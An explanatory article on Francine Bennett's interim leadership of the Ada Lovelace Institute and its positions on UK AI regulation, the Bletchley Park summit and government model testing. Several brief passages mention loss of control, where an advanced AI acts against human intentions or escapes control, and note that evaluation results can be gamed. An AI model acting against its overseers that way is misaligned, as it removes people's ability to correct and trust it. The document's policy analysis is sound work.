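# Francine Bennett and the Ada Lovelace Institute's AI policy agenda

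## Who is Francine Bennett, and what does she think about AI?

Francine Bennett is a data scientist who led the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute on data and AI, as interim director from May 2023 to June 2024. Governments were then making their first serious attempts to regulate AI. The UK Government published its white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI", in March 2023 and held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Bennett attended, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU settled its AI Act during her tenure. The Institute took positions on all three. Bennett often spoke for it in public, but other people wrote its main reports. Her own views are easiest to find in two long interviews, one with the technology news site TechCrunch and one on a podcast from the research arm of Infosys, an IT services company.

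### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. The foundation's partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. The Institute describes its mission as ensuring "that data and AI work for people and society", by which it means that the benefits should reach people justly and equitably. It does research and tries to change policy and practice.

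The Nuffield Foundation still funds the Ada Lovelace Institute. In *Our funders*, the Institute also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation for additional money, and credits its funders and partners with supporting its independence from government, universities and companies. The list includes no ministry or AI company, though the research council distributes public money. The Institute does, however, have ties to industry through its board, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor joined alongside two other new members, a responsible-AI director at Accenture and a research director at Google DeepMind, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

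### From mathematics to the interim directorship

Bennett studied mathematics and philosophy, and at first had little interest in anything applied. In TechCrunch's *Francine Bennett uses data science to make AI more responsible*, she recalls thinking that applied maths was "just calculation". She changed her mind when there was enough data to solve practical problems with machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples.

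Bennett was an early employee of Google, according to the British Library's short biography, *Francine Bennett*. She then co-founded and ran Mastodon C, a data science consultancy for local and central government, which introduced her to clients as an "ex-Googler and recovering mathematician". She was also a founding trustee of DataKind UK, which gives charities free help with data science, and later became vice-president of data at Healx, a biotech company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. She told TechCrunch that her authority on AI policy depended on her years of building and selling data products.

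She joined the Institute's board in 2019. The Institute has since called her a founder member, which is slightly loose, because the Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute* presents her as joining an existing board, alongside an economist, a journalist and a senior police officer.

Bennett was meant to serve as interim director for eight months. On 8 March 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) announced that Bennett would cover the maternity leave of the director, Carly Kind, from May to December 2023. Kind then accepted the post of Privacy Commissioner in Australia. The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* announced that Kind would leave in February 2024 and that Bennett would stay in charge during the search for a successor. In April, the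 Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) named Gaia Marcus, a former civil servant who had led work on the government's National Data Strategy, as the new director. Marcus took over in June 2024, and Bennett returned to the board after about thirteen months as interim director.

She was still on it on 24 February 2026, the date of her entry in the British Library register of interests. The entry also lists her as a member of the Gambling Commission's Digital Advisory Panel and of the British Library's board, which she joined on 1 October 2025 for a term ending on 30 September 2029. She chairs the committee that oversees the Library's large digital projects. Her paid work includes AI consultancy through a company she owns, Hidden Layer London, whose clients include the Alan Turing Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department is responsible for AI policy, so Bennett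 has advised a ministry whose plans the Ada Lovelace Institute assesses. She has publicly declared this work.

### Foundation models and frontier models

In July 2023, two months into Bennett's tenure, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer that tried to define two terms that recur in the policy arguments of these years.

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Stanford researchers popularised the term in 2021, and EU law uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The standard example in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered the chatbot ChatGPT. Other companies also built on it, including the language-learning app Duolingo and Be My Eyes, a service for blind people. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as predicting which of a bank's borrowers will default. The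 difference matters to regulators because a foundation model's benefits and harms are harder to foresee when nobody has fixed its purpose in advance. A fault in the model can also appear in every product built on it, and the companies selling those products may be unable to fix it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, so this year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two. The Institute was somewhat wary of the term because nobody had agreed how to measure whether a model qualified. Policymakers sometimes use the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy because they can count it, but it becomes a less reliable measure of ability as training methods become more efficient.

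### Bennett's own views

TechCrunch published its interview in early 2024, in a series on women working in AI. Bennett's answers probably date from late 2023, since she refers to the summit as an event of that year. The Infosys Knowledge Institute's podcast, *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility in AI with Francine Bennett* (2024), came out on 19 December, when she was back on the board and was not running an organisation. Her views in the two are consistent, but she is blunter in the podcast.

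When TechCrunch asked Bennett how to build AI responsibly, she began with the willingness "sometimes not to build or to stop". She complained that teams build up momentum behind a product, discover problems, and then add "guardrails" to contain them, without ever having made it possible to abandon the product. She wanted investors to ask early on how a company would know that it needed to stop, and what it would do then.

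This is good advice, but it leaves open who would make an unwilling company stop. A firm that stops while its competitors carry on puts itself at a disadvantage. Bennett seems aware of this. In the same interview, she looks for AI equivalents of crash tests for cars, a restaurant's liability for food poisoning, consultation before planning permission, and the right to appeal against an official's decision. All of these rely on law or public procedure, and none would work if it were voluntary.

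Her other advice to builders was to find out how all kinds of people will experience the system. This is partly to avoid harm, because a designer can make someone's life worse just by not realizing how different it is from their own. She also thinks it leads to better products, because a team that understands people's lives is more likely to solve a problem they actually have.

Bennett also worries about who is in charge of AI. On the podcast she described the leaders making the big decisions as "typically white male, Californian, 30-somethings". She was reluctant to put it that way, since she did not want a seat in any room because of her gender. Her argument is that building AI involves judgement calls. The makers of an image generator, for example, choose what data to train it on and which pictures it should refuse to produce, and in a fast-moving field they fall back on their own experience.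 A narrow group will therefore make choices that suit people like themselves. She thought that a wider group might also choose different things to build, and gave the industry's interest in weapons as an example. That example is weaker, as she half admitted by calling it a stereotype, because demand from defence ministries would explain the interest at least as well.

Ministers want to protect the public but are also intensely anxious about missing an economic opportunity, and Bennett accepted that some of what they need to know "cannot be known at the moment". She still thought they could go much further in demanding transparency about what data goes into models and how the models work. She also wanted somewhat more proactive regulation, so that governments would not wait for harm to occur, as they had with social media. These views are more a general direction than a programme, which the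 Institute had published in July 2023 as *Regulating AI in the UK*.

The podcast's host, Kate Bevan, ends every episode by asking whether AI is going to kill us. "No," said Bennett, adding that climate change would do so first. She named the energy that AI consumes and the concentration of power as real problems, and called the second "little discussed". Her answer to this stock question was too brief to be much of an argument, and it doesn't imply indifference to severe risks, which she had discussed before the summit on a Chatham House panel with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. She did not say whose power worried her, or what anyone should do about it. The Institute has since taken up the theme. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* includes the redistribution of power and opportunity among the Institute's objectives for 2025–28.

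Bennett also sees benefits in AI. She expects it to take over drudgery, as calculators did for bookkeepers, and thinks the resulting change in jobs is good. The work she told TechCrunch she was proudest of was technically modest, and included using machine learning to find unnoticed patterns in a hospital's reports of patient safety incidents.

### Her example: an impact assessment for the NHS

As an example of taking other people's experience seriously, Bennett pointed to the algorithmic impact assessment that the Institute had designed with the NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI unit. In such an assessment, a team works out how its system might affect people and society before putting it into use. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Institute's user guide to the process, was published more than a year before Bennett became director.

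Researchers and private firms need an assessment to get images from the National Medical Imaging Platform, which was still a proposal at the time. This applies whether they want the images for research, to train a new product or to test an existing one. They start the assessment once they decide to apply, and submit a first version with the application.

That first version takes three to five hours. The team meets, works through a template and writes up its answers. It describes the project and the people it will affect as specifically as it can, naming groups such as nurses or patients with a particular condition. It considers common ethical problems, including consent, surveillance, discrimination and the loss of skills among staff. It then imagines the best and worst cases, and for each one considers what happens if the system works as intended and if it fails. This is useful because a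 system can do harm even when it works as intended. Finally, the team lists the possible harms to each group, judges how important, urgent, difficult and detectable each one is, and proposes ways to reduce them.

A data access committee screens the applications. Each project that passes gets its own workshop, run by the NHS AI Lab, where patients and members of the public discuss what the project might do. An NHS-appointed rapporteur sends the committee a separate account of the workshop. The project team revises its assessment based on the discussion, and the committee then decides whether to release the data. The NHS publishes the successful assessments, and teams revisit theirs after two years, or sooner if the product changes significantly.

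The workshop and the rapporteur address the objection that a team will be lenient when assessing its own work. The committee can also refuse an application, a consequence that a voluntary ethics checklist lacks, but a company that can get scans elsewhere can carry on without permission. Outsiders learn little about refusals because publication is compulsory only for successful applicants, though the committee may release anonymised observations about the rest. Bennett told TechCrunch that developers should do the assessment as a condition of access to "healthcare data", which is broader than the imaging platform the guide covers. The Institute called the guide a sample version and said that the assessment did not replace medical device regulation or the separate data protection checks.

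### Did AI "slow down a lot"?

Bennett made one testable prediction. When Bevan asked her in December 2024 whether AI was at the top of its hype cycle, she replied, "I think it's going to slow down a lot in the next year", but added that the remark might make her look foolish. She expected a slowdown because people expected more than companies could achieve in a short time. She thought generative AI, which produces text and images, would eventually be significant, but that even the systems already on the market would take years to have their full effect.

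As a forecast about what AI can do, this looks wrong. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers the rule behind some coloured grids from a few examples. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, whose result Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also scored highly on the next version of the test, reaching 62.7% according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Bennett's year ended in December 2025, and only the 3% score falls within it, so these scores cannot show how much of the rise came in 2025. But they leave little room for a lasting slowdown.

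Bennett, though, was mostly talking about how soon businesses would see the benefits, and high scores are a poor guide to that. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and reported that most of the feedback on it was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at Astra's release that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

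On this reading, Bennett was closer to being right. Nearly two years after the podcast, Philippa Webb, a professor of international law at Oxford, observed in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* (Webb, 2026) that many AI tools still never get beyond the pilot stage. Webb's comment piece doesn't count failed projects. It fits Bennett's view that the benefits would come slowly, but it doesn't show that they slowed down in 2025.

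Bennett and Webb differ on the cause. Bennett told Bevan that projects go wrong when executives get excited about AI and then look for somewhere to use it. She advised them to decide what outcome they wanted and to fix their data, which is rarely as good as it could be. Webb thinks involving communities from the start may be the key, which is close to what Bennett had told TechCrunch about builders. Neither mainly blames the models' abilities. If weak models had been the main obstacle, far fewer tools should be stalling at the pilot stage now than in 2024, but nobody seems to have counted how many are.

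## How did the Institute want Britain to regulate AI?

In March 2023, two months before Bennett took over, the UK government proposed to regulate AI without passing an AI law. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would work out what fairness meant for a bank's AI, and the medicines regulator would do the same for drug companies. A team inside government would watch for new risks and help the regulators work together, but there would be no new AI regulator.

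Ministers wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, because some uses, such as getting medical advice from a chatbot, are much riskier than others, such as summarising an article. They thought existing regulators understood those uses best, and feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and slow the Government's response to new developments. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the system worked well without it.

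The Ada Lovelace Institute replied on 18 July 2023 with *Regulating AI in the UK*. Matt Davies wrote the report, with substantial contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve, so it shows the Institute's position under Bennett and not necessarily her own views. The Institute accepted the basic design and thought it could become a template for other countries, but said it would fail without new legislation and much more money. It judged the plans on coverage, capability and urgency, and made 18 recommendations.

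### Coverage: a worker with a bad rota

The coverage test is whether the principles would reach the whole economy. Finance and medicines have strong regulators, but no regulator oversees recruitment and employment as a whole, and often none oversees the government departments that pay benefits or look for tax fraud. People harmed by AI in these areas have to rely on general laws, mainly the Equality Act 2010 and the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept when it left the EU.

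The Institute commissioned a law firm, AWO, to find out how much those laws would help. AWO worked through three invented cases, assuming that the white paper took effect and that Parliament passed the data bill as it then stood. In one of them, an employer uses AI to manage shifts, and the system starts giving a worker fewer hours, at worse times.

She first has to find out that the software is responsible. AWO rated her chances as low to medium. Employment law entitles her to a statement of her pay, which might help a little.

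She could turn to two regulators, but neither specialises in workplaces. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the economy but has far too few resources to do it well. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has weak enforcement powers. Both know little about what happens inside a particular firm, and AWO thought they were unlikely to have prevented the harm.

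The worker's rights depend on the type of harm. She may have a claim if the system discriminated against her or misused her data, or if she lost her job. She has no claim for a general decline in her working conditions, which is probably the most common harm from a bad rota.

AWO called it impractical for her to enforce her rights, so even a good claim may be useless. To enforce her data protection rights, she would have to bring a civil case, which is slow and expensive. An employment tribunal could hear a claim about discrimination or dismissal, but only if she has a characteristic that equality law protects, such as her race, or the right employment status.

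Someone whose mortgage lender uses AI to analyse biometric data, such as their face or voice, would be better protected. The Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers, and the Financial Ombudsman settles complaints for free. AWO also thought that a benefits claimant misled by a government chatbot could realistically get redress, because an ombudsman handles complaints about government departments.

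The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed piloting an AI ombudsman. People could take any complaint about AI to the ombudsman, who would represent them, whereas a regulator has to balance different interests. The ombudsman would also tell the Government what kinds of harm people were suffering. The Institute pointed out that the Government was planning advice services for businesses that wanted to apply the principles, but nothing similar for the public.

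An ombudsman would make complaining cheaper, but it can't help people who don't know they have been harmed. The mortgage applicant can already complain to an ombudsman, yet AWO still rated their chances of discovering the harm as poor because the algorithm is opaque. The Institute's proposal would work much better alongside another of its ideas, a right to meaningful information about how a system reached a particular decision.

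AWO's cases are also hypothetical, so they show gaps in the law but not how many people those gaps affect. The gaps do not seem to have closed. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) describes the harms of managing workers by algorithm as largely unaddressed by existing rules. The Institute and AWO have since done a similar analysis of AI assistants, including the latest chatbots, and concluded that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

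### Capability: powers, liability and money

The Institute also worried that regulators would be unable to do what the white paper asked of them. Some regulators had warned the Government that they might have no legal basis for considering the principles. If a principle seemed to conflict with a regulator's statutory duties, the duties would probably take precedence. Regulators' powers also varied, and many could not demand the code and data needed to audit an AI system.

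In Recommendation 6, the Institute called for a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. The report's summary places this duty on "legislators", but the detailed text says "regulators", which is clearly what the Institute meant. Ministers had already suggested such a duty, but the Institute wanted a firm commitment. It also worried that a regulator could satisfy a bare duty to "have regard" by announcing that it had done so. It wanted regulators to report progress to Parliament against specific targets and to publish data that outsiders could check.

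Regulators mostly look at products when a company sells or uses them, so they may never reach the company that trained the underlying foundation model, even if only that company can fix the fault. Large developers can also use their bargaining power to pass legal risk to the smaller firms that build on their models. The Institute recommended that the Government clarify who is liable for harm, and perhaps move some liability back to developers. It also wanted regulators to have a common set of powers, including some that apply to developers before harm occurs.

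This was one of the Institute's better arguments because it addressed ministers' worries about growth. Britain's strengths in AI lie mostly in products and services built on other companies' models, so British firms are likely to bear a lot of the risk if it flows down the supply chain.

The Institute also wanted much more funding for regulators. It compared AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicines, where regulation costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

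### Urgency: a law for foundation models

The Government expected to have the first version of its framework ready in mid-2024. The Institute thought that by then companies would have built foundation models into everyday products, and that bad practices would be harder to correct. It asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time for legislation on these models as soon as possible.

The Institute also wanted to require developers to notify the Government when they began a large training run, and to provide access to their training data, internal audit results and supply chain information. The requirements would cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain, not just frontier models.

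The Ada Lovelace Institute was willing to start with voluntary agreements and make them compulsory later. This was pragmatic, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised to give the Government early or priority access to their models. But more than three years later, Britain still relies on voluntary agreements. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that this guarantees neither pre-release access to models nor disclosure of incidents.

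### The data bill and solely automated decisions

The Government wanted to rely on existing law but was also trying to loosen some of it through the data bill. The Institute's first recommendation was to rethink the parts of the bill that would make AI less safe, including the rule on solely automated decisions.

Article 22 of the UK GDPR banned fully automated decisions that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, with a few exceptions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives the example of software that screens job applicants with no human oversight. An employer could use it only if an exception applied, for instance if the decision was necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant.

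The data bill would have reversed the default by letting organisations make most solely automated decisions as long as they had safeguards, such as a way for people to contest the outcome. It would have kept a stricter rule for decisions that used especially sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or ethnicity.

Davies objected that this would move the burden of proof from the organisation to the individual, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. That is legally imprecise, since organisations would still have had to provide the safeguards, but he had a point in practice. An organisation has to justify automating the decision under a ban, whereas under the bill it could go ahead, and the person affected would have to notice a problem and complain, which the worker with the bad rota would struggle to do.

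Ministers presented the bill as a way to reduce the cost of complying with data protection law. They argued that a clearer rule on automated decisions, with safeguards, would increase confidence in AI. The old rule did have loopholes. The TUC (2023), the federation of British trade unions, criticised the bill but also complained that employers would routinely claim that an employment contract made automation necessary.

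The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the July 2024 election, but the new Labour government put a very similar rule into the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The rule took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make a significant decision about someone by solely automated means if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data.

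Labour dropped most of the bill's cuts to record-keeping and impact assessments. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) advises that employers who automate hiring decisions must still carry out a data protection impact assessment.

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published a report on automated recruitment, based on evidence from more than 30 employers. Many did not recognise when they were using automated decision-making, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026), and A&O Shearman notes that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. These findings support the Institute's objection, because an employer who doesn't realise a decision is automated is unlikely to offer the safeguards. But they also count against the old ban, which had applied until a few weeks earlier and evidently hadn't stopped these practices. The ICO now says it will take action against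 employers who ignore candidates' rights, and whether it does may matter more than the wording of the rule.

### A bill that never came

In February 2024 the Government responded to feedback on its white paper. It asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April and offered £10 million to help regulators build their expertise. It kept the principles voluntary, but accepted for the first time that it might eventually need binding rules for the developers of the most capable models.

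Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election, but the technology consultant Heaton (2026) pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that it had still not introduced a bill by September 2026. Britain still governs AI mainly through laws on subjects such as data protection, employment and consumer rights.

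On 14 September 2026, after an inquiry lasting more than a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee called the law "patchy and confused". It had heard about AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and it criticised large developers for passing liability to companies with less power to prevent harm.

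The committee of MPs and peers recommended an AI bill, a new AI regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations also included a duty on developers to carry out due diligence, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee identified very similar problems to the Institute, especially on liability, but proposed stronger measures. In 2023 the Institute mainly wanted to strengthen existing regulators, and suggested a "backstop regulator" only as one option for the areas they did not cover.

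The Government does not seem keen to legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he was talking about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

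John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without permission, but that doesn't amount to a ban on training. Narayan's argument also concerns only models built in Britain, so it doesn't address the case of a British worker whose employer uses a model trained in California. The white paper's argument that existing regulators can deal with harmful uses is a better defence of his position, but the Institute and the Joint Committee have both disputed it in detail.

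The Government had two months to answer the Joint Committee. On 1 December, the campaign group Open Rights Group posted its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which ten organisations and experts complained that the 14 November deadline had passed without a reply. By then, MPs on the business committee had added their own list of gaps in the rules for frontier models, including mandatory incident reporting and liability.

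### Which recommendations did the Government adopt?

By December 2026 the Government had acted on seven of the Institute's 18 recommendations, mostly in part.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Rethink parts of the data bill | Labour dropped most of the cuts to record-keeping and impact assessments, but kept the change on automated decisions |
| 5. Explain how the principles apply where no regulator is responsible | The Government published voluntary guidance for recruitment in March 2024, but has no general answer |
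| 9. Give regulators much more money | They got £10 million in 2024, well short of what the Institute wanted |
| 12. Support standards and other voluntary tools | The Government did so, as it had already planned |
| 14. Review how existing law applies to foundation models | The 2025 Act made ministers report on copyright and AI, but did not make them legislate, as Stephenson Harwood notes |
| 15. Build the Government's own understanding of AI | The AI Security Institute now tests advanced models |
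| 17. Bring a range of voices to the summit | Some people from outside government and industry attended, including Bennett |

Recommendation 18, to consider public investment in AI, is too vague to score. Ministers had already announced £900 million for computing when the Institute made this recommendation.

The government does not appear to have acted on the other ten recommendations. They include the AI ombudsman, the statutory duty on regulators, the clarification of liability, mandatory reporting by developers, and two proposals for involving and funding civil society groups. Ministers were willing to publish guidance, pay for research and spend modest sums, but they have not passed any of the new AI legislation that the Institute thought essential.

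It is hard to tell how much the Institute influenced even the seven. The UK government's guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) lists the Institute as a contributor. The law firm's legal director, Ravi Naik, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but that doesn't show that the Institute's work shaped the committee's conclusions. In July 2023 the Institute claimed that the Government had adopted ideas from one of its earlier reports, including the central team to support regulators. It also claimed credit for "statutory rules" that regulators would apply, although the principles in the white paper had no statutory force.

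## Was the Bletchley Park summit's idea of AI safety too narrow?

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government chose to focus on frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this ignored most of the harm AI was already doing, and argued for a wider view before, during and after the summit.

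### The Government's case

In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including accidental, psychological and economic ones. It then chose two dangers for the summit. The first was misuse, such as using a new model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human values and intentions. The scope also included a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

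Ministers accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered, but thought other people were already working on them. The OECD and the Council of Europe had projects, and British regulators would handle these problems at home under the white paper. Frontier risks had no such forum, and they seemed urgent because companies might soon release much more powerful models whose abilities even their builders could not predict. A small meeting with a narrow agenda also seemed more likely to produce results.

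This is a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting, but its weakness is that it assumes British regulators could deal with everything else. The Institute had disputed that assumption at length that July.

### Four kinds of harm

On 7 September 2023, the Institute published a blog post about the summit. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted the harms from AI into four kinds:

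- Accidental harms happen when a system fails or does something nobody anticipated, as when a self-driving car crashes.
- Misuse harms happen when people use AI maliciously, for instance to generate misinformation.
- Supply chain harms come from the way companies make AI, and include poor working conditions and damage to the environment.
- Structural harms come from changes that AI makes to society, the economy or politics, such as a few companies coming to dominate a market.

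Of the Government's two dangers, misuse is on this list, and loss of control would be an extreme kind of accident. The summit's main focus therefore left out supply chain and structural harms altogether, along with more ordinary accidents and misuse.

Davies and Birtwistle wanted all four kinds to count as safety problems. They pointed out that people in other fields use the word broadly, and gave the example of food safety, which they took to include keeping food affordable. But stretching "safety" to include prices and market power would make it cover most of AI policy, and a summit on all of that might have achieved very little.

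Their argument about context was stronger. They said that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on its technical ability. A model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people affected. In a case that the law firm AWO analysed for the Institute, software gives a worker a bad rota, which it can do without being technically advanced.

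They also objected that a moving frontier was a poor target for regulation. Some people in the industry had claimed that no model then in use qualified as a frontier model, and Davies and Birtwistle worried that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. The Government's eventual wording avoided this by including models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones available. But the objection still matters for legislation, because a law that covered only the frontier would stop applying to a dangerous model once a competitor overtook it, even though the model would be no safer.

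Davies and Birtwistle did not think governments had to choose between the two sets of risks. Testing systems before release and making developers more accountable would help with both.

### Bennett and Bengio at Chatham House

A week before the summit, Bennett discussed it with Yoshua Bengio and three other panellists at Chatham House, the international affairs think tank. Bengio, who spoke first, was worried about AI that helps attackers write malicious software or design chemical weapons, and about disinformation that could damage democracy. He added that nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as intended, and that competition was pushing companies to move fast.

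Bennett thought he had made "a very good case" for taking frontier risks seriously, but called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". She worried that governments would forget about the algorithms already in people's lives and put off the national regulation they knew they needed. She said that existing regulators probably couldn't regulate the algorithms within their remits. She wanted the Government to get on with fixing this, since the institutions already existed and mainly needed more capacity.

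The chair, Olivia O'Sullivan, asked whether everyday and catastrophic risks needed separate processes. Bennett replied that they were "very intertwined", because understanding the models better would help with both. Bengio, who had joined by video, gave her a thumbs up.

An audience member then said that we regulate banks so they don't fail and aircraft so they don't crash, and asked what the big risk with AI was. Bennett doubted that there was a single big risk even in those cases, and used cars as an example. We don't want cars to crash, but we also want low emissions and good seatbelts, and we have rules about where people can drive and park. Nobody could measure all the harms of cars with one metric, and she thought the same was true of AI. She suggested working out which types of harm matter and how to track each one before and after a system goes into use.

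This was a good answer to the question, but it is a weaker reply to the Government's position, because it can still make sense to hold a summit on one part of AI safety even if AI causes many kinds of harm.

Bennett said that she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes, and their comments in the discussion support this. Both wanted more capable regulators and a say for countries outside the small group that leads in AI. Bengio also warned that AI could threaten democracy by concentrating power in a few organisations, which is a structural harm in the Institute's classification.

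Bennett and Bengio differed mostly on where to start. Bengio wanted governments to register the largest models, track the computing power needed to train them, and license them so that governments could withdraw permission if a system proved unsafe. He accepted that this dealt with "only part of the picture". Bennett would have started with existing regulators and the uses of AI they already oversee.

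Katie O'Donovan, Google's UK public policy director, disagreed with Bennett more directly. She said British regulators such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority were already acting on everyday risks. If she was right, a narrow summit would have done little harm. AWO's findings suggest she was too optimistic, at least about jobs and workplaces, which neither of those regulators covers.

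### What happened at the summit

The countries at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the opportunities and risks of AI. They also supported a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Bengio. Several governments and companies agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release.

On the first day of the summit, seven organisations and five individual experts published a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories included the Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones covering independent testing, legal liability and stronger powers for regulators. They argued that a society without the institutions to handle current problems would be unprepared for future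 ones.

That argument is convincing for liability, since the same law could apply to a biased hiring tool and to a model that helps a hacker. It is less convincing for specialised work, because a better-funded equality regulator still could not tell whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

The signatories also demanded that any new research institute be independent of industry and study AI where people use it. They said governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay measures that the evidence already supported. They complained that the Government had invited only a small subset of civil society, and admitted that they could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

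The discussions were broader than the agenda. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Some suggested that social harms might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights. But the main agreements were all about frontier AI, so the Institute's criticism fairly described what the summit produced. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, also says the summit put long-term risks at the forefront, though it calls the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

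### The AI Security Institute

The Government used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its remit was wide at first, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Seven other countries have since set up similar bodies, but Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says only the British one is well resourced.

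In May 2024, near the end of Bennett's time as interim director, Davies, Birtwistle and their colleague Andrew Strait assessed its first six months. Their post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Safety first?* (2024), draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do.

They thought these tests were useful but could not establish that a product was safe. A developer can train a model on the test questions, which makes the results meaningless. Small changes to a model can also remove its safety features, so the version the government tests may behave differently from the one the public uses. Testing a foundation model such as GPT-4 also reveals little about an app built on it, because safety depends on who uses the app and what they use it for.

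Access was another problem. They cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given the government testers the early access the testers had asked for. When the testers did get access, they could usually only send the model prompts and see how it responded, and they could not inspect its training data.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle proposed that the government testers work with sector regulators to test products in use, starting with AI tools that the Government was itself piloting. They also wanted Parliament to let the testers and regulators demand access to models and training data, and block the release of anything that seemed too unsafe. Effective regulation would probably cost more than £100 million a year, some of which might have to come from a levy on industry.

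The Government moved in the opposite direction in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's tests still rely on companies' cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China, but says it faces a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

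### Why involve the public?

One reason the Institute wants the public involved in decisions about AI is that experts can miss things. Davies and Birtwistle noted that fake pornography mostly harms women, while poor conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-paid workers in poorer countries. Which harms seem most serious therefore depends on who takes part in the discussion. Bennett similarly said at Chatham House that someone from Nigeria would probably see the harms and benefits very differently.

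The other reason is legitimacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that nobody can legitimately make decisions about AI without considering the views of the people AI affects most. This would apply even if the experts got everything right.

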